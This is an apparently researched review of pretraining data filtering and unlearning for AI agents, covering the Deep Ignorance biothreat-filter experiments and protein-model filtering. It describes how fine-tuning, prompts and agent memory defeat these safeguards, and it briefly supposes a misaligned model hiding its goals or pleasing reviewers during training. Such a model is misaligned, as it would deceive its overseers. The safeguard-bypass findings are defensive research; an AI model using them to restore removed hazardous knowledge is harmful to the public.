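# Pretraining data filtering and unlearning for agents that learn from their own experience

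## Removing knowledge from a model, and agents that keep learning

Data filtering and unlearning limit what an artificial intelligence (AI) model knows. Filtering removes chosen material, such as texts on dangerous viruses, from a model's data before training. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities. Developers use both for safety, reasoning that a model cannot pass on dangerous knowledge it lacks, however a user asks. Both methods suit models that stop learning when training ends, but many AI systems now keep learning afterwards. An agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, can look things up, keep notes for later, practise and sometimes run experiments. Whether removal still achieves much in such a system depends on which parts hold knowledge and what can change them.

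### How developers build a language model

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. Each error changes the weights slightly. The model absorbs whatever helps with prediction, without anyone entering facts one by one. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, describe pretraining as giving models abilities "essentially indiscriminately".

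Few developers publish every step of training, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, did so for its Olmo 3 models. According to the paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data, added 100 billion tokens to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, including some examples of instructions and step-by-step reasoning. A further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, trained it to handle long documents. For the larger model, with 32 billion weights, these three stages took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 specialised chips.

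Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant or an agent, took about nine more days. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is better. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The task setting and its scoring rule make up an RL environment. A common example is a programming problem with automatic tests.

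Developers can screen data at every stage of training. For pretraining, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of duplicate passages, not-safe-for-work content and sensitive personal information, and leaves detection of specific harms to future work. Mid-training needs a separate filter because developers add a lot of specialised material at that stage, often scientific, that was not in the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered both pretraining and mid-training data to train a language model without texts related to biological threats. Developers also screen fine-tuning data, sometimes for more ordinary reasons. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the developers of an earlier Olmo model removed instructions that mentioned a date cutoff, because these were associated with models inventing cutoff dates.

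Reinforcement learning is harder to screen. A developer can inspect the tasks and scoring rules in advance, but not the attempts the model learns from, because the model produces them during training. Development can also continue after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, counts updates after deployment as a separate stage, in which companies fine-tune a model again or connect it to databases of recent facts.

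### Filtering, unlearning and refusal training

A model's training corpus is far too large for people to read, so filters run automatically. In one common design, a keyword list lets most documents through immediately, and a small trained classifier judges the rest by their content. Filters can act on whole documents or, as in the work of Rathi and Radford, on single tokens. In their methods, either the model still sees the unwanted token but is not trained to predict it, or a blank marker replaces the token.

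With either unit, the aim is a model that does as badly as possible on the "forget" subject and about as well as before on the "retain" subjects. Researchers usually test this with harmless knowledge that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge because the two tend to go together. Rathi and Radford use medicine as the proxy and try to keep the model's knowledge of the rest of biology.

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) say that the changed model should show nothing of what a chosen set of texts taught it, and that its other abilities should not suffer. Ordinary training lowers the loss −log M(y | x), where M(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct continuation y after the text x. The simplest unlearning technique, gradient ascent, raises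 that loss on the texts to forget. Done crudely, it also destroys unrelated knowledge, so practitioners usually add a term that preserves the model's behaviour on other text. Other techniques push the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards random noise.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two aims of unlearning. One is to remove the influence of particular data on the weights, and the other is to stop certain content from appearing in the output. A developer can be sure of removal by training a new model from scratch without the data. Researchers call this the "gold standard", but it is too expensive to do often. Most unlearning methods for generative models only make unwanted output less likely, and the information may stay in the weights.

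To the extent that a filter catches everything it should, filtering does in advance what the gold standard for unlearning does later, which is to train a model without the unwanted data. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) concludes that no unlearning method can remove knowledge more thoroughly than never training on it. So if a perfectly filtered model can reacquire knowledge, an unlearned model can too. The unlearned model may also still contain the knowledge it was supposed to lose.

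Even if developers could remove data perfectly, they would still have to decide which data to remove. Bogen and colleagues use Spider-Man as an example. Deleting every copyrighted picture of him may still leave pictures of people in Spider-Man costumes at Halloween, but deleting everything to do with spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue would make the model much less useful for other things. Dangerous chemistry is similarly hard to separate from ordinary chemistry.

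Refusal training teaches a model, during post-training, to decline certain requests, but leaves the knowledge in the weights. Rathi and Radford stress that users can still reach that knowledge, either through a jailbreak (a prompt worded to get round the refusals) or through further fine-tuning. The literature does not always separate unlearning from refusal training. Barez and colleagues list fine-tuning on stock answers such as "I don't know" among the unlearning techniques, while Bogen and colleagues think output suppression has more in common with training a model to behave well. The useful test for distinguishing the two is whether the weights still hold the knowledge. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) draws a similar contrast between limiting what a model acquires in pretraining and teaching a capable model to reject harmful behaviour afterwards.

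Filtering may be a poor tool for shaping dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way, such as refusing requests. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without knowing anything in particular. In practice, developers combine filtering with further training. Beam's developers filtered the corpus and then, separately, trained a copy of the model on examples of the principles it should follow.

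### Why developers remove knowledge

The most pressing reason to remove knowledge from a model is that anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall such models, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use them unmonitored. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months, and makes tamper resistance a key goal. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights. Researchers usually express it as a relearning cost, which is the data, computing time or money needed to bring the model back to the level it would have had without removal. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) write in *DETER* that a limit on an open-weight model's knowledge has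 to last after release and fine-tuning, and that filtering resists fine-tuning better than unlearning does.

Companies that keep their weights private also have a reason to keep some knowledge out of their models. They can automatically filter a model's inputs and outputs, but Rathi and Radford observe that low-effort jailbreaks defeat even these filters. A jailbreak is of little use against a model that lacks the knowledge the attacker wants. Rathi and Radford say most leading laboratories already do some basic filtering of pretraining data.

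Some models know about their own situation, including who made them, how training works, and what biases the human reviewers have. A misaligned model, one whose goals differ from its developer's, could use this knowledge to please reviewers or to hide its goals during training. Barez and colleagues raise the possibility that removing the knowledge might limit what such a model can do. They also note in the same paper that removing knowledge can take away useful abilities. For example, knowledge of security flaws helps an attacker, but it also helps a model avoid writing flawed code.

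### An agent that learns from experience

A compact way to describe such an agent comes from *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a paper that introduces a test of how well agents improve with practice. Its authors write each step of learning as

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here n counts the updates, θₙ denotes the model's weights before update n, and sₙ denotes everything the agent retains outside its weights, such as notes, records of past tasks and reusable code. This saved state sits in the harness, the software around the model that feeds it context and carries out its actions. Experience, eₙ, is whatever becomes available to learn from, including training examples, tool results, feedback and rewards, whether the agent gathered it or somebody supplied it. The operator Uₙ is the procedure that turns θₙ, sₙ and eₙ into new weights, new saved state or both.

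Suppose an agent calls an accounting program in the wrong format and gets an error message. The call and the message are part of eₙ. If the agent writes down the right format for next time, sₙ₊₁ contains a new note but the weights don't change, so Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁). If its developer later fine-tunes the model on a month of such records, the weights θ change too.

Now let n = 0 mark the day of release. After three updates the agent's state is

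(θ₃, s₃) = U₂(U₁(U₀(θ₀, s₀, e₀), e₁), e₂)

Filtering the training corpus and unlearning before release affect only one term on the right-hand side, θ₀. They do not affect the notes and tools in s₀ that the developer ships with the agent, or e₀, e₁ and e₂, which do not exist yet when the filter runs. The number of unscreened terms grows as the agent works. The agent's behavior at a given moment also depends on its prompt, including anything that a search has just returned.

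### The fixed-corpus assumption

Filtering and unlearning give lasting protection only under a premise that usually goes unstated: that the data screened before release settle what the system will know. This is the fixed-corpus assumption. Rathi and Radford come close to stating it when they write that "model capabilities directly distill their training corpora". It fits what Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, call the train-then-infer paradigm, in which developers train a model, freeze it and expect it to perform without further change. In the notation above, the assumption holds if every update leaves θ and s as they were, if prompts bring in nothing new, and if the model cannot work out the missing part from the rest. Each condition can fail, which gives removed knowledge four routes of return:

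- A user or a search tool puts the missing information into the prompt, and the model uses it with no change to θ or s.
- Somebody trains the model further on data that contain the missing knowledge, which then enters θ.
- The agent saves what it has found or done, and s carries the knowledge into later tasks.
- The agent works the knowledge out by reasoning from what it still knows or by running experiments, which is re-derivation.

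Shumailov and colleagues use a toy example to show how little a model may need to recover removed knowledge. Suppose a cat is anything with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is something big and striped that gallops. Even if a developer perfectly deletes the concept of a tiger, the model still needs "cat", "big" and "striped" for other purposes, so a user can reintroduce the concept by describing a big striped cat. Shumailov and colleagues write this as M(X) ≈ M′(prompt + X), where M is the original model, M′ is the model after removal and X is the removed material. With the right prompt, the two models behave about alike. Deleting the parts as well would also remove the model's concept of a zebra. The example is an argument about definitions, and it doesn't show how often a real model could assemble the pieces of a real science without help.

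One route can also lead to another. An agent may find a fact by searching, save it in its notes, and retain it in its weights after the next round of fine-tuning.

The assumption still holds better for some parts of the system than for others. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe that the weights of deployed models mostly do not change in response to new interactions. The saved state around them changes instead, though some agents update their weights as well. The developer of an open-weight model cannot control whether others change its weights.

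One response would be to keep systems fixed on purpose. The position paper *Position* (2026) presents the argument that developers can test a fixed system exhaustively, list its failures and know its limits before anyone relies on it. The paper rejects this approach because the world changes around a fixed system, which then degrades or needs people to step in, and both outcomes carry risks. That may be a fair defence of continued learning, but it does not help filtering, because the original filter was not applied to what the system learns later.

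Developers could instead extend the screening to each new eₙ and to each change in θ and s. Chen and colleagues want safety checks at every update and again whenever the agent reuses what it stored. They also warn that harmless information can become unsafe when an agent reuses it more widely than its source justified, which a filter that detects only hazardous text would miss. Repeating the removal also does cumulative damage, according to Barez and colleagues, because each new round of unlearning starts from a model that previous rounds have already damaged.

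## A language model trained without biothreat texts

Removed knowledge can return when somebody trains a model further or puts the missing text in its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* (posted August 2025, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) tested both routes. O'Brien and colleagues at the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several language models from scratch, some on the whole corpus and some on a filtered one, and kept everything else the same. Any gap in knowledge between the two kinds of model therefore comes from the filter, whereas a comparison of two companies' finished products could not isolate the filter's effect.

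Public experiments of this kind are rare. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for the project, said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025) that most academic and non-profit groups cannot afford them. She said the companies that can afford them keep quiet about pretraining because of competition and copyright risk.

### The filter and the models

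The filter is a keyword list followed by a classifier. The list holds 6,178 technical terms, which the team extracted, with help from another language model, from research papers that experts had labelled as containing proxy knowledge. About 91% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the corpus. The classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, gives each remaining document a probability of containing proxy knowledge. The expert labels covered only scientific papers, but the same knowledge may appear on the web in a lecture or a news story, so the team also had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams.

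The keyword list is crude. It caught 98% of held-out documents with proxy knowledge, but between 42% and 56% of the documents it flagged, depending on the test set, contained none. O'Brien and colleagues accepted this because they would rather remove too much than too little. Their "strong" filter dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of mid-training documents. Their "weak" filter did the same in pretraining, but in mid-training it kept flagged documents that the classifier cleared, and removed only 4.96%. Even the classifier was strict, rejecting a document if the estimated probability that any passage contained proxy knowledge was above about 1%. A variant that used the classifier at both stages with a 50% threshold removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of mid-training documents.

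The team replaced the filtered-out text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. For the weak filter, they used flagged documents that the classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. One team member later called this choice subtle but important, because the extra general biology makes up for most of the harmless knowledge that the filter removes.

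The most thorough version of the filter needed 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training one model. It used a larger share of chip time, running for about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors, or roughly 2,900 chip-hours, compared with about 15,600 chip-hours to train one model. A developer has to filter a corpus only once and can then train any number of models on it.

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion in pretraining and 50 billion in mid-training. O'Brien and colleagues did not aim to build a competitive model, and they stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50% on their main test. They put more scientific text than usual into mid-training so that the unfiltered model would know enough biology for a filter to make a difference. They also skipped instruction training, so the models could answer test questions but could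 not act as chatbots or agents.

### A test that rewards guessing

The main test was WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Experts wrote its 1,273 multiple-choice questions to cover knowledge that serves as a proxy for the knowledge needed in biothreat work. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%.

Someone who knows no biology can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest option. When the team showed three other language models the options without the questions, the models scored between 50% and 55%. A model can therefore do well on WMDP-Bio by using patterns in how correct answers tend to be written, so its score overstates how much it knows.

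O'Brien and colleagues made two corrected versions. For the first, they deleted the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. The second, with 1,076 questions, is a "cloze" test, in which the model never sees the options side by side. Instead, the researchers compute a score for each possible answer a to the question q:

score(a) = (1/|a|) · log M(a | q)

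Here M(a | q) is the probability the model gives answer a after question q, and |a| is the answer's length in tokens. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Without dividing by length, short answers would have an advantage, because each additional token lowers the answer's probability.

The corrected versions gave these results, next to MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, and an average over four tests of general ability that includes MMLU:

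| Model | Corrected multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

The filtered models score at or near chance on the cloze test. On the corrected multiple-choice test, their lead over chance is about half the unfiltered model's. General ability hardly changes, except that the strong filter lowers the MMLU score by less than two points. The team were surprised that they could discard so much text, most of it probably harmless, with so little loss of general ability. They concluded that developers should worry more about removing too little than too much.

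A model could also score low because the filter removed examples of multiple-choice questions, leaving it unfamiliar with the format. To check, the team trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents from other subjects. Both gained about two points on the corrected test, so the gap between them remained, and missing knowledge is the better explanation for the low score.

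Even the unfiltered model had learned little biology, scoring only 11 points above chance on the cloze test. It scored 36% on that test and 43% on the corrected multiple-choice questions, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model of similar size, scores 46% and 65%. The experiment shows that a filter can keep scores near chance for a model that would have learned little biology anyway. It doesn't test whether the same filter would do this for a model that would otherwise have learned as much biology as Llama.

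### Further training on hazardous and harmless text

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, one of the strongest existing safeguards, to the unfiltered model, which had already learned the hazardous material. Circuit breaking trains small additions to the network so that hazardous text produces internal activity unrelated to what it produced before, while ordinary text produces the same activity. This disrupts the model's processing when it encounters the hazardous subject. If nobody has tampered with the model, circuit breaking and filtering work about equally well. Circuit breaking does slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering does slightly better on cloze questions.

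Filtering and circuit breaking gave different results when the team trained the models further on the biothreat-related papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of this training. The filtered models also improved, but were still noticeably below that level at the end. Other researchers had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer, so the team describes filtering as more than ten times as resistant as those safeguards.

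The tampering took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, roughly 0.2% of the chip time that went into training one of the models. It did not bring the filtered models all the way up to the level of the unfiltered ones, so full relearning must take more compute, but the experiment doesn't show how much more. The team concede that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount", and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands. They expect good data to be the main obstacle. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and data that were actually dangerous should be harder to put together. This is an estimate that depends on the price of expert labour, which capable agents may bring down.

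Some public statements overstated the results. Stephen Casper, in the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, said that the resulting model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The models did acquire some of the proxy knowledge with further training, though more slowly. In EleutherAI's own, more careful account, O'Brien and colleagues write that they looked for tamper resistance rather than tamper robustness. They do not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data, but they hope it is enough against people who have little data.

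The result with harmless text may matter most for an agent under continued development. When the same models were trained on ordinary Wikipedia articles, with no biothreat material, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biothreat questions did not change. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore accidentally disable circuit breaking. Filtering has an advantage over suppression here because it leaves no biothreat knowledge for routine updates to restore, but its protection lasts only until new training data contain the missing subject.

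O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false information about biothreats. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biothreat-related papers in two ways, one introducing errors that a non-expert would not notice and the other altering the text radically. They mixed these documents into mid-training, expecting this to make the model harder to retrain than filtering alone would. The model did relearn slightly more slowly, but only on the multiple-choice test. On the other tests, the false documents helped no more than filtering alone, and they often raised the model's score on the biothreat questions. The team suspect that text resembling biology, even when wrong, made the model better at guessing what a right answer looks like. They also rewrote each paper separately, so the false claims may never have added up to one consistent false belief.

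### Answers in front of the model

None of these tests gave the model anything to read, as a search tool usually would, so the team designed a second test to cover that case. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biothreat-related papers. The questions had to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Each model took the test "closed-book", with only the question, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt.

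The filtered models scored close to chance on closed-book questions but nearly as well as the unfiltered model on open-book ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the small gap remains because a model may do best when it can combine what it reads with what it already knows. Filtering removed the facts but left the ability to read a scientific abstract and pick out the answer, which the model gets from its training as a whole.

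After the team applied circuit breaking to the filtered models, the models failed to answer correctly even when the prompt contained the answer, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. The two methods therefore partly make up for each other's weaknesses, since filtering holds up better under further training and circuit breaking holds up better when the text is in the prompt. The combination was also more resistant than either method alone to direct interference with the model's internal activity and to prompts containing worked examples.

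But none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning and open-book access together. Fine-tuning disables circuit breaking, and the abstract supplies the missing knowledge. Anyone with the weights can do both, so combining the defences does not remove this weakness in open-weight models.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that the open-book test is easier than real searching, because the model always gets exactly the right passage, with nothing misleading around it. An actual agent has to find the passage, and may find several that disagree. The questions also ask for one fact that the abstract contains. Using a dozen retrieved papers together, for example by noticing that a method in one solves a problem in another, would require much more background knowledge, and a filtered model might fall further behind there. The experiment didn't test this, but it does show that a search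 tool can undo most of the filter's effect on questions of fact.

Companies that keep their weights private could use the same finding. They could filter a model's training data, store the sensitive material in a separate database, and connect the model to it only for trusted users, such as vetted biologists. The model would help those users with dual-use work, meaning work with both beneficial and harmful applications, while everyone else would use the model without the database.

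### Whether search adds anything for a person who could search alone

In a 2025 footnote, O'Brien and colleagues argued that the open-book result was not too worrying because a model with a search tool probably offers "limited uplift". Uplift is what a person can achieve with a model beyond what they could achieve without it. If a filtered model can only pass on hazardous information that its search tool finds, and the person could use the same tool, the model gives them nothing they couldn't have found themselves. The footnote does not appear in the matching passage of the version they published at ICLR.

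The argument is sound if the model only finds and repeats text. By autumn 2026 Kyle O'Brien, the paper's first author, no longer believed this. He attributed the mistake to thinking too much about the chatbots of summer 2025 and too little about their successors. His main evidence was his own work. He knows how to program, yet he gets a great deal of uplift from Claude agents that run his experiments day and night. That uplift has little to do with access to information, because the agents supply a large amount of labour in a field where he is already competent. By the same reasoning, a person who could find every relevant paper might still gain a lot from an agent that read them all and worked on the problem for days.

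This makes the open-book result more important. In 2025 the result seemed to mean only that public information could get past the filtering. But if an agent's main contribution is the work it does, it can apply that work to the filtered subject as soon as it has the texts. O'Brien now thinks the paper gave too rosy a picture. He would have emphasized more that attackers can still fine-tune an open-weight model or supply the missing text in the prompt, and he also cites Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, on this point. In his view a robust solution would stop open-weight models both from learning the hazardous subject and from reasoning about it in the prompt. He expects this to take new science rather than more of the existing techniques, and he doubts that even aggressive filtering will keep working as models improve.

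O'Brien's example is strong evidence about software, where an agent can run its code and see at once whether it works, but weaker evidence about biology, where much of the difficulty lies in laboratory work that an agent with only a computer cannot do. The size of the uplift probably varies a lot between fields. Still, the 2025 argument depended on uplift being small wherever a person can search unaided, and his experience shows that this is not true in general.

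Filtering is still useful, and O'Brien doesn't claim otherwise. He objects that companies may treat it as a robust solution when it is only the simplest measure available. The paper had recommended filtering as one layer among several, and that recommendation still holds because filtering stops people who have no relevant data, lasts through ordinary fine-tuning, and works without monitoring by the developer.

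Some of the replies to O'Brien were more favourable to filtering than he was. One person, who gave no reason, had gone from pessimism to something like optimism about it. Another doubted that any developer of open-weight models presents filtering as a complete solution. A third thought it mattered little, because the developers who advertise filtering mostly release weak models. O'Brien disputed this last point, citing Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as a counterexample. The discussion also cited Sarah Edwards, a British member of parliament, who asked at a hearing with the AI Security Institute in October 2026 why a model for specific public-sector tasks needs training on everything in the world, when a narrower one would surely be easier to contain. A narrower model would avoid much of the trade-off that developers of general models face, since a tax office's assistant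 does not need to know virology.

### Anthropic's experiment and its later doubts

Anthropic published a filtering experiment in the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. The experiment, described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. The team scored every document in the corpus with a classifier and removed those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. They call the models medium-sized but don't specify the size.

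They measured the effect relative to chance:

retained share = (filtered accuracy − 25%) / (unfiltered accuracy − 25%)

Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Relative to the 25% expected from guessing, that is a drop from 8.7 points to 5.8, which gives the study's headline figure of a 33% reduction. There was no significant loss on general knowledge, code or prose. On the original, uncorrected WMDP-Bio test, the same formula gives somewhat larger reductions for the filters in *Deep Ignorance*, about 42% for the weak filter and 46% for the strong one. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions, models and filters.

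Chen and colleagues at Anthropic also tried a filter that slightly increased the trained model's hazardous knowledge. Of the six ways they tested to detect hazardous documents, asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet directly did best on their labelled examples, but it was too expensive to run over the whole corpus. They instead had a small classifier choose documents for the larger model to review, and this was the filter that failed. The labelled examples were synthetic, and the team suspect that they differ too much from real web pages. A filter's accuracy on test documents is thus a poor guide to what the trained model will know, and the only reliable check is to train a model on the filtered data, which is expensive. More recently, Rathi and Radford found that filtering single tokens removes as much of the unwanted ability as filtering whole documents but removes less of the wanted ability, so filters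 can probably still be improved.

Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning and in-context prompting, the two tests that tell us most about agents, to future work. In 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, said the company had decided against relying on filtering as a defence against chemical and biological weapons. Removing only very specific information had a fairly small effect on what the models could do. Broader filtering had mixed results, and Wei thought that making it work would probably mean removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would be much less useful to scientists. He also expected the problem to get worse as models do their own research with tools instead of relying on what they have learned. Anthropic had tried filtering what came in through tools, but found that this did not give enough assurance. The company prefers classifiers that check a model's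 inputs and outputs during use, because it can update them when new jailbreaks appear.

A member of the *Deep Ignorance* team replied that Wei had left out most of what readers would need to judge his account, including how elaborate the filters were, whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on nearby subjects, and whether its tests were textbook questions or agent tasks. The same person suggested a way to avoid the trade-off. A company could pretrain one model on filtered data, give it to nearly all users, and continue pretraining a copy on the removed material for a small group of registered scientists. This would rely on a filtered model's ability to learn the missing subject from enough data, which is a weakness in an open-weight model.

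A more basic objection came up in the same exchange. If an agent with a web browser could still find the knowledge despite perfect filtering, the developer would need another way to prevent misuse, such as training the agent not to look or monitoring what it does. If that worked, there would seem to be no reason to filter. I think the objection has force for a company that controls access to its model, although filtering would still help if somebody stole the weights or got past the monitors. It has much less force for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot count on either the training or the monitoring.

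### From a small question-answering model to a frontier agent

The models in *Deep Ignorance* are very different from the agents people now use. They have 6.9 billion weights, handle only text, had no instruction training or reinforcement learning, and answered one question at a time. O'Brien and colleagues list most of these limits. They add that WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge, whereas causing actual harm may also require other abilities, such as using tools or interpreting images. A better attack than theirs might also have extracted more from the models.

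The findings do not all carry over equally well to larger models, but the failure on the open-book test probably does. A 6.9-billion-parameter model with no instruction training could already read an abstract and use it, and a frontier model reads far better, so there is little reason to think that filtering would stop it from using biothreat information it finds by searching. The test also understates the problem for agents, since an agent can read many sources, save what it finds and return to it later.

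The good results are less certain to carry over to larger models. Larger models usually learn more from each example, so they might need fewer than 305 million tokens to recover a missing subject. They may also infer some of the missing material from related knowledge, which a weak model can hardly do. But a larger model also has more biology knowledge to lose, so filtering might open a wider gap than the 11 points available on the cloze test here. Testing a single model size can't show which of these opposing effects is stronger.

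The comparison between methods does carry over, because it doesn't depend on the model being small or unable to act. Harmless fine-tuning did not give the knowledge to a model that had never learned it, but it quickly removed the protection from a model of the same architecture, trained on the same amount of data, whose knowledge had only been suppressed. Researchers still need to train filtered and unfiltered pairs of models at several sizes to see whether the gap between them widens or closes. EleutherAI and Geodesic Research, another research group, have wanted to run such a study, but in 2026 they still lacked the computing power and hoped to start in the second half of the year.

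## Protein models trained without viral sequences, and the cost of restoring them

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering on models of proteins instead of text. The researchers trained 23 models at five sizes, some on a full corpus and some on a corpus without viral proteins, and measured how much further training it took to restore the missing ability. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, but undoing it cost under 80 US dollars of computing time even for the largest. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where several of the researchers work, published the results in October 2026.

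### Proteins as text

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty standard kinds. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters, one per amino acid, and public databases hold tens of millions of these strings. A protein language model learns from them much as a text model learns from documents. Training hides some of the letters, and the model predicts them from the letters on either side. A model that predicts well has learned regularities it was not explicitly taught, such as which amino acids can replace each other.

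Biologists use these models to predict what a mutation will do and to help design new proteins. Developers usually release the weights. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) explains that the models are smaller than the largest language models, which makes them easier to train, share and modify. It adds that developers have sometimes cited their data filtering to justify an open release. Maiwald and colleagues used the design of ESM-2, a family of protein models from Meta, partly because so many people build on it. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026) counts 1,196 biological models, 253 of them adapted from an existing model, most often ESM-2. Further training is a normal use of these models, so a safeguard has to keep working after it.

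### What the models lost

The full corpus held about 49.5 million sequences. Filtering it was much easier than filtering the web because each database entry records the protein's source organism. The narrowest of the team's four filters removed proteins of viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the corpus). A wider one removed all viral proteins (0.88%). The widest also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones (4.8% in all). Every model, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, trained on the same number of tokens, 315 billion, where each token is one amino acid.

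The basic test measures how well a model fills in a hidden letter in a protein from outside its training data:

error(x) = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x with position i hidden)

Here n is the length of protein x, and p is the probability the model gives to the true amino acid at position i. Lower values are better. The unit is the nat, and a rise of 0.1 nats means the model gives the true amino acid about 10% less probability on average. The team also used these probabilities to rank mutations by how well the altered protein should work, and compared the ranking with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated. They also used the models' internal activity to predict which distant parts of a chain touch once the protein folds.

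Removing every viral protein from the training data raised the error on viral proteins by 0.006 nats in the smallest model and by 0.173 nats in the largest. Mutation ranking did not clearly worsen below 650 million weights, but at 3 billion the average correlation over 31 viral datasets fell by 0.124. Contact predictions for viral proteins became 2.8 percentage points less precise. The error on non-viral proteins changed by at most 0.008 nats at any size, and contact predictions for them improved slightly in the largest models.

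In these protein models, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral mutations widened with size, at least up to 3 billion weights. Between 8 million and 3 billion weights, the unfiltered models' correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196, and the filtered models' by only 0.071, or 36% as much. On non-viral mutations, the filtered models gained 99% as much as the unfiltered ones. Rathi and Radford found that the gap also widened with size in text models of up to 1.8 billion weights. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and corpus, so small differences between sizes are uncertain. They also stopped after 150,000 training steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2. The gap was still growing when they stopped, so longer training would probably have enlarged it.

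Retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the total rise in error in the largest model trained without viral proteins. The unfiltered models predicted that family best, so filtering had the most room to reduce performance there. Filtering changed little in several other families because the unfiltered models had learned little about them. ESM-2 models do worse on viral proteins than other protein models, and filtering might reduce performance more in a stronger model design.

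In models with 650 million weights, removing only some viral families left predictions for the remaining families mostly unchanged, and the models did not make up for a missing family by generalising from the others.

### What it cost to restore

The team then trained the filtered models further on the removed viral sequences, checking at intervals whether they had caught up with the unfiltered model of the same size. All of them caught up on average error. The table gives the results for the widest filter. The extra error is averaged over all viral test proteins, and the compute is the amount needed to catch up on one large group of them, mostly from viruses that infect bacteria. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.

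| Weights | Extra viral error from the filter | Computing to catch up | Cost at $4 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.007 nats | under 0.04 exaFLOPs | under $0.15 |
| 35 million | 0.02 nats | under 0.04 exaFLOPs | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.09 nats | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 0.16 nats | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 0.26 nats | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

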